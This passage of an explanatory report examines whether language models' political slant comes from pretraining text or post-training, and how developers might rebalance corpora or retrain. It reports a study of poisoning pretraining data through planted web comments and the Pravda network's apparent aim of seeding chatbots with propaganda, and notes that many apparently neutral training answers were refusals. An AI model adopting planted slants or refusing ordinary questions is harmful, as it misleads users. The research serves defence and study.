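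Tam argues that forced-choice tests may explain the left lean in earlier studies, because a model that has to agree or disagree can't give both sides. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Americans of both parties also saw a left lean in the free-text answers that Westwood, Hall and Grimmer showed them.

The sharpest contrast between a base model and its assistant version is in how they judge countries rather than parties. *It's the humans, not the data* tested this by describing incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asking models which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China. The chat version favoured China by 2.91 log-odds, or odds of about 18 to 1. Alibaba had pretrained the model mainly on Chinese text, so this is good evidence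 that a Chinese corpus does not automatically produce a pro-China model.

It is weaker evidence that post-training created the preference from nothing. The researchers acknowledge that base models may have biases that their multiple-choice questions didn't reveal. The format also affected the chat version of Qwen. When it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China somewhat. Six of the seven model families shifted in the direction expected from the developer's home country, but with only seven families, that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.125).

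### What fine-tuning examples do

To observe the effects of post-training, researchers need to control it themselves. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly during training. The 550 test questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", cover 11 topics. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The paper defines drift as the change in the average probability of each stance between two points in training.

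Researchers compared two popular collections of training examples: WildChat, which contains real conversations, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers, mostly about everyday tasks. After training on WildChat, Llama 3 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Qwen 3 4B also gave more neutral answers after training on WildChat and more supportive ones after training on Alpaca.

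The stances followed the examples, though neither dataset's creators set out to teach a view on immigration. Of the conversations related to the test topics, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. Alpaca's lean probably reflects agreeableness more than politics, because its examples tend to support whatever the topic is.

Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral conversations and found that 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced discussions. A developer who measured only stance would think that WildChat had made the model fair, when it had largely trained it to refuse. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers, so a slant that first appears in one company's fine-tuning may have begun in another company's preference training.

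Similar evidence comes from much larger models, though it concerns safety instead of politics. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning only. On tests of refusals, cheating and moral dilemmas, these models scored much like the released versions, which had also gone through all the later training stages. The researchers do not extend this finding to other companies' models, and it may not hold for political slant.

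### The value gap in preference data

After fine-tuning the models, Bhatia and colleagues applied preference training with standard public datasets and concluded that it changed the models' values very little. They explain this by the "value gap", their term for the difference in stance between the preferred answer and the rejected one. They treat each answer's probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition as coordinates and measure the distance between the two points. If the preferred answer scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0 and the rejected one 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the gap is 0.14. If one answer fully supports immigration and the other fully opposes it, the gap is 1.41, the largest possible.

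In most pairs in standard datasets, the two answers differ in length, tone or style but take much the same position. If both support immigration, for example, rewarding the preferred answer and penalising the rejected one have opposite effects on the model's stance that largely cancel out. The model learns to write longer or more polite answers, but its political slant changes little.

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues widened the gap by having a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones, using three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a reward model, and it penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on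 the pairs, comparing it with a fixed copy of itself. SimPO also trains on the pairs but doesn't use a fixed copy.

The table gives the changes in probability on immigration. The last two columns are for Llama 3 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Method | Standard pairs: change in support | Wide gap, support preferred: change in support | Wide gap, opposition preferred: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
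| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

The value gap made a very large difference with DPO. The effect was even larger on abortion, where training in one direction raised support by 0.84 and training in the other raised opposition by 0.90. Preference training can evidently override what fine-tuning established, at least in the short run.

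The explanation fits the other two methods much less well. Under SimPO, standard pairs raised support for immigration slightly more than the wide-gap pairs did, and under PPO, the wide-gap pairs that favoured support had no effect. Standard pairs also raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration, so a developer can't assume that ordinary preference data will leave a model's politics unchanged.

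Bhatia and colleagues attribute the contrast between methods to the methods' mathematics, such as PPO's penalty for changing the model too much. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) 20 times that of the other two methods, which may account for some of DPO's advantage. In another of their runs, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54, so it does not always preserve a model's stances.

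### A political slant from apolitical facts

A stage can also introduce a slant when its data contains almost no politics. Fulay and colleagues studied reward models, whose scores guide methods such as PPO. They generated 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics and scored them with three public reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. People's political preferences could explain this, because the models were trained on human judgments of which answers were better.

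Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts, including science questions and claims based on Wikipedia, and three sizes of Pythia model, which gives 12 combinations. They removed the political content they found, which was about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of each of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The lean usually grew with model size.

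The researchers also checked whether style was responsible. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more negatives, for instance, a reward model might confuse the two. A simple model that counts short runs of words would pick up the same pattern. It did for one dataset, generated by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not clearly for the other three.

The results by topic do not support another possible explanation, that the models lean left in general because left-leaning statements are more often true, although this could explain the lean on climate change. The models trained on facts leaned left over three times as much on labour unions as on climate change, and whether unions are good for workers has no clear factual answer. These models also preferred left-leaning statements on immigration, but right-leaning ones on the death penalty and taxes.

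Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* mentions the further possibility that the models already associate truth with certain political views and that training on facts strengthens the association. If so, the slant comes from both stages, because pretraining supplies the association and training for truthfulness makes it affect the scores. This remains a conjecture, and Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, whose preferences may not fully carry over to a chatbot. Still, a developer can't rule out a dataset as a source of the slant just because it has no political content.

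### Separating the stages by experiment

If two stages can combine to produce a slant, a developer has to vary both. Suppose a developer has two base models, one trained on the current corpus and one on a politically balanced corpus, and two sets of post-training examples, current and balanced. Training each base model on each set gives four assistants. Here are invented scores for their support for more migration, on a scale from −1 to +1.

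| Case | Current corpus, current examples | Current corpus, balanced examples | Balanced corpus, current examples | Balanced corpus, balanced examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the examples | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Both together | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the top row, changing the examples lowers the score by 0.40 and changing the corpus lowers it by only 0.10, whichever the developer does first. In the bottom row, the slant appears only when the current corpus and the current examples are used together. Correcting either one is enough, so the developer can choose the cheaper correction. The developer could not distinguish the two cases by comparing the base model with the finished assistant.

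None of the studies above ran this full experiment on political slant. Bhatia and colleagues came fairly close. They trained two families of base model, Llama and Qwen, on the same two sets of examples, and each set had a similar effect on both families. But the Llama and Qwen corpora may be as politically alike as the ones Ceron and colleagues compared, in which case the experiment hardly varied the corpus.

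In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining text of otherwise identical models and kept the post-training the same. The models came to rank moral values such as truthfulness differently, although the benefits shrank when the post-training data did not match. This is causal evidence that a corpus can affect a model's values even when post-training is identical, but the models were small and the values were not partisan.

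Few developers can afford to pretrain a second model just to diagnose a slant. A cheaper method is to fine-tune the same base model on the same prompts with different example answers. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* used this method to investigate why Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. The researchers trained the Gemini base model twice on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, once with Olmo's original answers and once with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The doubts persisted only with the Gemini answers, which suggests that they came from the answers rather than the prompts or the base model.

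The researchers then narrowed the search to 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts, and doing the reverse removed them. But deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the others left the doubts almost unchanged. The researchers are not sure why. The remaining answers may have contained milder versions of the same habit, or the doubts may have fitted the general character that those answers taught the model.

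The method would carry over to politics, though the result may not. If a developer deletes every fine-tuning example about migration and the slant does not lessen, the corpus isn't necessarily the source, because the remaining fine-tuning examples could be causing it. A better test is to replace the migration answers with ones from a model that leans the other way, and also to try replacing all the answers. If the slant remains after every replacement, the base model is the most likely source.

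### How far the findings agree

The results from Ceron's team and Bhatia's team are compatible. Pretraining could give a base model many political positions, more of them on the left than on the right, and the fine-tuning examples could determine which of these the assistant expresses and how consistently. This would explain why Olmo 3's base model already leaned left but its fine-tuning data contained stronger stances, and why the same Llama model became neutral or supportive on immigration depending on its fine-tuning examples. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so when they call fine-tuning the dominant influence, they mean dominant within post-training.

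The disagreement about base models' political slant is harder to resolve because the studies used different models, questions and ways of handling incoherent answers. An average of their results would mean little. A developer has to test the base version of the particular model, preferably with free-text answers as well as forced choices.

On present evidence, post-training is the better place to look first. Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues changed models' political stances, sometimes drastically, while the evidence on pretraining's political effects is mostly correlational. A developer could begin by counting the stances and refusals in the fine-tuning answers, then measure the value gap in the preference pairs and run matched political statements through the reward model. If those look balanced, the swap experiment can show whether they are. A buyer who can only send questions to the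 finished chatbot has to ask the developer for these results.

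## Changing the pretraining corpus

If the swap experiment suggests that the slant comes from the base model, a developer can change the text that model learns from. The developer classifies the documents by their politics, removes some, repeats others or adds new ones, then trains a model on the altered corpus and tests it. The changes can be small, but it is hard to know whether they will work, because most experiments with political text train an existing model further on slanted documents instead of training a new one on a balanced corpus.

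### Balancing the Dolma 3 sample

Ceron and colleagues drew a sample of 473,837 documents from Dolma 3. Their classifier labelled 18,196 of them left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning. A developer could equalise the numbers by dropping 7,936 left-leaning documents at random, which is only 1.7 per cent of the sample but 44 per cent of the left-leaning documents.

The developer could instead keep everything and repeat the right-leaning documents. Each would have to appear 18,196 ÷ 10,260 = 1.77 times on average, so all of them would appear once and about 77 per cent a second time. A model may memorise documents that are repeated too often. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, repeated scarce text at most 2.5 times when they trained a model for 34 European languages, citing research that found a higher risk at three to four repetitions. Balancing Dolma 3 would take much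 less repetition than that, but The Pile, with 2.55 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one, would go slightly over 2.5. The developer could also combine the two methods, which would mean removing fewer left-leaning documents and repeating fewer right-leaning ones. Keeping three-quarters of the left-leaning documents in the Dolma 3 sample and repeating a third of the right-leaning ones gives roughly 13,650 of each.

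Adding new documents avoids both the loss and the repetition, but it takes a lot of text. At the same rate, a corpus of a billion documents would need about 17 million more right-leaning ones. *POLITICS* (2022) collected the pages that 11 American news outlets had published over more than 21 years. This yielded 3.7 million articles on US politics from across the left, right and centre, over a third of which were then discarded so that each ideology contributed equally. A developer who needs several times as many articles will be tempted to have a language model write them.

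### What the classifier misses

Sampling error barely affects this calculation, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is only 1.73 to 1.82. Classification errors affect it much more, because the classifier often labels left-leaning documents as neutral.

A classifier's recall is the share of documents of a given kind that it finds. On news articles, recall was 59 per cent for the left and 75 per cent for the right; on a small set of documents from Dolma, it was 81 and 89 per cent. Dividing the number of documents found by the recall estimates the true number. Based on the news figures, the sample contains an estimated 30,800 left-leaning and 13,700 right-leaning documents. Dropping 7,936 left-leaning documents to make the classifier's counts equal would still leave about 22,900, or 1.67 for every right-leaning document.

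| Source of the recall figures | True ratio of left to right before | After dropping left-leaning documents | After repeating right-leaning documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 2.25 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| Dolma documents | 1.95 | 1.26 | 1.15 |

These estimates are rough because they ignore neutral documents that the classifier wrongly labels as political. Repeating documents leaves less skew than removing them because it increases the number of labelled documents, so the political documents that the classifier missed make up a smaller share of the political text.

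A developer who knows the classifier's recall can allow for it, but the correction could backfire. With the news figures, the developer would have to drop about 17,200 of the 18,196 left-leaning documents the classifier found to reach true parity. More than nine-tenths of the remaining left-leaning text would then be text the classifier had mislabeled as neutral. The model would learn right-wing positions largely from open advocacy and left-wing positions from documents that sound impartial, so it might well come to treat left-wing positions as neutral.

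A better classifier would help, but running it would take a lot of compute. Ceron and colleagues used two models with about 30 billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), and the smaller, faster classifiers they tried performed poorly on the same documents. They also checked the direction of the imbalance without a classifier, using the known leanings of news outlets in three of the corpora, and again found more text from the left. This method can detect a skew, but it can't identify which blog posts and forum threads to remove.

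### Equal numbers of documents, unequal arguments

Even if a classifier labelled every document correctly, equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents would not be a good target, because the two sides emphasize different topics. Ceron and colleagues found that both sides wrote a lot about the federal government, climate protection and China. But racial and LGBTQ minorities, renewable energy and affordable housing were more common topics in left-leaning documents, while taxation, Christianity, gun laws and policing were more common in right-leaning ones.

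A corpus with 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning documents can still be slanted on migration. Suppose 30 of the left-leaning documents support more migration but only 10 of the right-leaning ones oppose it, because most of the other right-leaning documents are about taxes and guns. The corpus then scores +0.5 for migration on the scale from the previous section, (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*). Repeating right-leaning documents at random would mostly give the model more text about taxes and guns.

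The developer could balance each issue separately, much as pollsters weight respondents by age and region. This requires labelling each document's stance on each issue, and people don't always agree on the labels. When two annotators labelled 200 documents from Dolma, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.80 for restrictive migration policy but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. The automatic stance classifier's accuracy also varied by issue, with 85 per cent of its labels correct on environmental protection and 69 per cent on law and order. Migration is therefore one of the easier issues to balance, and a method that works for it may not work as well for public spending.

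Document counts also ignore length. Pretraining sums the loss over tokens, so a long essay has far more influence than a short comment. If left-leaning documents were on average 50% longer than right-leaning ones, equal numbers of documents would give three left-leaning tokens for every two right-leaning ones. The quality of the writing probably matters too. A model trained on careful essays for one side and insults for the other could end up much better at arguing for the first, however many tokens each side has.

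For factual questions, equal numbers are the wrong goal, because a corpus should not contain as many false statements about crime rates as true ones. Ceron and colleagues warn that giving every opinion equal room could mean including defenses of Nazism. Instead of equal balance, they ask developers to document what is in the corpus. Documentation is a reasonable minimum because it lets outsiders see the developer's choices, but it does not reduce the slant.

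### Training on partisan news and Reddit

Most experiments that show an effect of political text use continued pretraining, in which researchers train an existing model further, in the same way, on new documents. This approximates changing the original corpus but takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch.

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. The researchers trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. They removed text that looked hateful, to avoid creating hateful models. Then they gave each copy the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to 10.

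Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift highlighted in the paper came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its score on social questions from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and news by 0.64. News had the larger effect on its economic score, perhaps because newspapers write more about the economy. Training on more documents, or going through them more times, did not push the scores to either extreme.

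Feng and colleagues suggest that the shifts were small because it is hard to alter what a model learned in its original pretraining. If so, that is a reason to correct the corpus before pretraining. But the Political Compass Test is a weak measure, as Kamal and colleagues' experiment with film reviews showed, so the small shifts might be little more than noise, though the shift of six points is hard to dismiss.

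*CommunityLM* (2022) trained versions of GPT-2 on tweets from Republican and Democratic communities and had them continue the words "Fauci is a", referring to Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Democratic version's most likely next word was "hero", at 10.4 per cent. The Republican version's was "liar", at 3.0 per cent, but "hero" still had 2.1 per cent, so training on partisan text had changed which view was more likely without removing the other.

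The shifts also affected how the models performed on other tasks. Feng and colleagues trained four of the partisan RoBERTa models to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples for each. The left-leaning models were better at recognising hate speech against groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, while the right-leaning ones tended to be better at recognising it against men and white people. Each was less likely to flag misinformation from its own side's media. Balanced accuracy on misinformation, which gives true and false items equal weight, was 88.8 per cent for the unaltered model and 86.0 per cent for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. A developer who changes the political mix of a corpus should therefore retest the model on tasks like content moderation as well as political questions.

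When Feng and colleagues combined the judgments of several partisan models, balanced accuracy in detecting misinformation rose to 90.9 per cent, higher than any single model's. This is an argument for keeping both sides' text in the corpus. They also warn that filtering can amount to censorship and exclude people from political participation.

### Chinese state media

Research on government propaganda provides much better causal evidence. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies, including an experiment with the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese text.

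The researchers continued pretraining copies of the model, each on one of three Chinese collections: newspaper articles that the government had scripted, unscripted articles from state-controlled media matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, or ordinary web pages. Every copy then had the same post-training on instructions in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a copy that had received only the post-training. If the Chinese documents had made no difference, each copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

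After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also raised the figure, but by less. The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar events under the same government, so the difference between their effects must come largely from how they were written. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China is a democratic country. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on web pages called China autocratic.

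The effect may be smaller in a commercial model. Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to offset the articles, and it was trained on them last, when training tends to have the most influence. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so they did not reproduce full pretraining. Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. They expect such influence to be strongest where an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that few other countries use and that is scarce in the training data. American partisans produce a lot of text, but they write in English, which is widely used and common in training data, so 6,400 of their articles would probably have a much smaller effect.

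The other five studies connect this mechanism to models that people use. Two of them looked for state media in training data. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, shared long passages with scripted articles or with a state-approved news app. That was about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. The contents of commercial corpora are secret, so the researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

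The remaining three studies examined commercial models' answers. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the translated answers without knowing which language each came from. For questions about China, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for other questions. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party produced a similar pattern in several models. Across 37 other countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in that country's language. These results are correlational, and ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama 2's answers more favourable, so state media cannot explain all of the gap between Chinese and English answers. Together with the experiment, though, they are convincing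 evidence that slanted text in a corpus can slant the answers users receive.

### Filtering by address and by topic

A filter meant to remove propaganda has to examine a document's text as well as its web address. Only 12 per cent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to propaganda came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would remove around 370,000 documents and leave about 2.7 million copies and excerpts on other pages.

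Waight and colleagues could match the text because they had over 700,000 articles from the state's scripts and its app to compare it with. A developer who wants to reduce a partisan slant has no such reference collection. Two people who argue for open borders may not share a single five-word sequence, so the developer has to judge text by its topic or stance, which is subject to all the errors described above.

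The Latvian company Tilde has used this kind of filter. Bergmanis and colleagues trained its 30-billion-parameter model, TildeOpen, from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. They first blocked websites on public and custom lists, including Russian state outlets under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of sites that published over 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024. They still found a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, as the Chinese findings would suggest. They therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic and removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

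They argue that Russian should be treated differently because Russian law suppresses one side of these debates. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web pages on the war mostly give the state's view, whatever people in Russia think. They applied no topic filter to the other languages, where writers can disagree openly. A count of opinions would be a weaker justification because it wouldn't show why the text is one-sided.

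A topic filter removes a Russian exile's essay against the war along with the propaganda, and Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance from sources such as forums. The model presumably has to get much of its information about the war from text in other languages, and it is an open question whether that information carries over when someone asks in Russian.

Nobody yet knows whether the filter worked. The researchers tested TildeOpen on grammar, reading comprehension, school and exam knowledge, translation and memorisation. It did well on several of these, scoring 99.0 per cent on grammar against 95.7 to 96.7 per cent for three comparable models, so the filter evidently did not prevent it from learning its languages. But the researchers did not test for political bias, because they say suitable tests do not exist for most of the 34 languages, and they lacked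 the resources to train a second model without the filter. They say the model may still produce Russian propaganda. TildeOpen shows that a developer can filter a large corpus on political grounds, but provides no evidence about how this affects slant.

### Text planted for models to read

People can also slant a corpus deliberately. Bergmanis and colleagues cite investigators who concluded that the Pravda network existed mainly to get its articles into the training data of language models, since few people read them. They also cite an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

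An outsider could plant text in a pretraining corpus by posting it in the comment sections of ordinary web pages, without running a network of websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found that most planted comments would not survive the crawling and filtering that turn web pages into a corpus, but estimated that the rest could end up in about 0.13 per cent of the documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

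To test whether such text matters, the researchers trained small models from scratch on a subset of Dolma 3 in which they had planted a little text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up one token in a thousand raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After ordinary fine-tuning on data with no planted text, the model preferred that company 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for a model trained without planted text. Fine-tuning removed less of the effect in the smallest model, where 7 of the original 19 percentage points remained.

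This seems to contradict the Chinese experiment, in which the slant was still obvious after post-training, but differences between the set-ups could explain it. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, before being post-trained in English and tested in Chinese. The planted comments were scattered through pretraining, and the fine-tuning and the test were in the same language as the comments. A partisan slant in an English-language chatbot is more like the planted-comment experiment, except that political documents make up about 5 per cent of a pretraining corpus, while the planted comments made up a tenth of a per cent. The result for company preferences is therefore a weak basis for predicting how much of a partisan slant would remain.

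Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page and filtering them more strictly, or giving less weight to pages that anyone can write on. Both measures make manipulation harder, but they also remove ordinary people's political arguments. If one side argues more in comment threads, this would skew the corpus. A developer who balances a corpus should measure its balance again after every such filter and every new crawl of the web.

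### Training a new model from scratch

A developer cannot use continued pretraining to determine what a rebalanced corpus would do, because it adds text to a model that has already learned the old slant, whereas rebalancing would prevent the model from learning part of that slant. Training on the new text last probably exaggerates its effect, but the earlier training on the old text probably reduces it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

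The effect of removing text is particularly uncertain, because the experiments above only added it. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that altered pretraining data to see which facts a model would learn. Adding relevant documents generally helped the model learn a fact and removing them generally hindered it, but neither worked every time. A political stance is presumably harder to remove than a fact, because a model can pick it up from thousands of documents that never state it outright.

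No published study appears to have trained a general-purpose model from scratch on a politically rebalanced corpus and measured its slant. Elon Musk's plan to retrain Grok on a rewritten body of human knowledge would go further than rebalancing, but it is still only a plan. Minder and colleagues varied the pretraining text of small models, but they did so to teach moral values rather than to correct a partisan lean.

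The closest experiments to training a model from scratch on a politically rebalanced corpus are those that train models only on historical text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. That corpus is less than 1 per cent of the size of Olmo 3's, yet the model's understanding of language was reasonable. To avoid reintroducing modern language, they also restricted the answers in its fine-tuning data to the vocabulary of historical documents. Anyone who rebalances a corpus politically needs a similar precaution, because fine-tuning on answers from a left-leaning chatbot could restore the slant.

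A model trained only on old text can also pick up old prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, one model produced a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Another, given a neutral newspaper opening, wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first prompt named the topic. They fit the idea that a model gets its attitudes from its corpus, but they are weak evidence about the effect of dropping 1.7 per cent of a modern corpus, because here the entire corpus was replaced with old text.

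Small models make it practical to test such modest changes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Training one took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT, an older standard model. The researchers measured social stereotypes, such as those about gender and race, by checking how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence to its opposite. Methods for reducing bias in finished models had very similar effects on the small model and on BERT, which suggests that the small model is a fair substitute.

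They then changed the corpus itself in several ways and trained new models each time:

| Change to the corpus | Effect on stereotypes | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word | Clear reduction | Slower learning, nearly caught up later |
| Add the same number of random duplicate sentences (control) | Small reduction | Similar loss |
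| Remove toxic sentences | Large reduction | Slight loss |
| Remove the same number of harmless sentences (control) | Smaller reduction | Similar loss |
| Have a language model rewrite toxic sentences politely | Surprisingly small reduction | Slight gain |

The controls indicate that the content of the sentences mattered, not only the size of the corpus. Rewriting gave a weak result, and Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model brought its own style and biases into the corpus. A developer who asks a left-leaning chatbot to rewrite partisan articles neutrally could run into the same problem.

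Stereotypes are easier to correct by changing the corpus than political slant is. Swapping "he" and "she" usually leaves a sensible sentence, but no word swap turns an argument for a carbon tax into an equally good argument against one. These small models also only fill in missing words, so they cannot write an answer to a political question. Trhlik and colleagues say any promising method still needs testing on larger models.

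A political version of the experiment would need models large enough to write coherent answers, perhaps the size of the largest that Graf and colleagues trained, which took about nine hours on four multi-processor machines. Researchers could pretrain one model on the original corpus, one with left-leaning documents removed, one with right-leaning documents repeated, and controls with equal numbers of random documents removed or repeated. Each would need several runs with different random starting points, because two runs on the same text can differ. All the models would then get the same post-training, and the researchers would measure their stances on each issue before and after it. If the rebalanced models differed from the controls only before post-training, the developer would have little reason to rebuild the corpus.

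## Changing the model with fine-tuning and preference training

A developer who can't afford to pretrain again can train the existing model further instead. This takes thousands of examples rather than billions of documents, and sometimes only one graphics processor. The developer can show the model the answers it should give, show it pairs of better and worse answers, or let it write its own answers and reward the good ones. Each method can move a model's politics in either direction. Making the model fair is harder, because the training can easily produce a new slant or answers without substance.

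### Fine-tuning on chosen answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-word penalty as pretraining, but usually applies it only to the answers. To correct a slant on gun control, a developer collects questions about guns, has someone write a balanced answer to each, and trains the model to predict those answers. The training data contains no bad answers for contrast, so training does not separate the features that matter from the ones that don't. If every balanced answer opens with a remark about how divisive guns are, the model will learn to make that remark too.

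The same procedure works with partisan answers. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version | Main human-written sources | Passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | Magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*; writers such as Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | Magazines such as *National Review*; writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
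| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, and a book by Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Each version also learned from answers that GPT-3.5 had written in the desired style. LeftWingGPT's training text was about a millionth the size of Olmo 3's corpus. Even so, on a set of 11 political quizzes, the first two versions moved left and right respectively, as intended, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre.

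Quizzes are weak evidence, as Kamal and colleagues showed with film reviews, and Rozado did not train a control version on neutral text. But two copies of the same model moved in opposite directions, and a general side effect of fine-tuning would probably have moved both the same way.

DepolarizingGPT is the most relevant version for anyone correcting a slant, and the hardest to judge. Its quiz scores were near the centre, but strong opposing views that cancel out could also produce such scores, although Rozado thinks this was true only of the base models he tested. Its idea of moderation also came largely from one think tank and one book, and another organisation's idea could have produced a different "neutral" model.

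### Preference pairs

Preference training adds the bad example that supervised fine-tuning lacks. In DPO, the method that moved stances most in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, the developer supplies a prompt, a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses DPO to get unbiased summaries even from biased prompts, gives an objective that comes to this for a single pair:

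loss = −log *σ*( *β* [ log( *p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*) ) − log( *p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability the model gives a whole answer, and *p*₀ is the probability given by a fixed copy of the model made before training. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to their starting probabilities.

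Suppose the prompt is "Should people need a licence to buy a gun?"

- **Preferred:** "Supporters say licences keep guns from people who would fail a background check. Opponents say they burden law-abiding owners and do little about illegal guns."
- **Rejected:** "Yes. Licences keep guns from people who would fail a background check, and responsible owners have nothing to fear from them."

With *β* = 0.1, the loss changes as follows.

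| Stage | Preferred answer's probability, relative to the start | Rejected answer's probability, relative to the start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Early in training | 2 times | 1/2 | 0.63 |
| Later in training | 100 times | 1/100 | 0.34 |

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 100-token answer becomes about a hundred times more likely if the probability of each token rises by an average of about 5 per cent.

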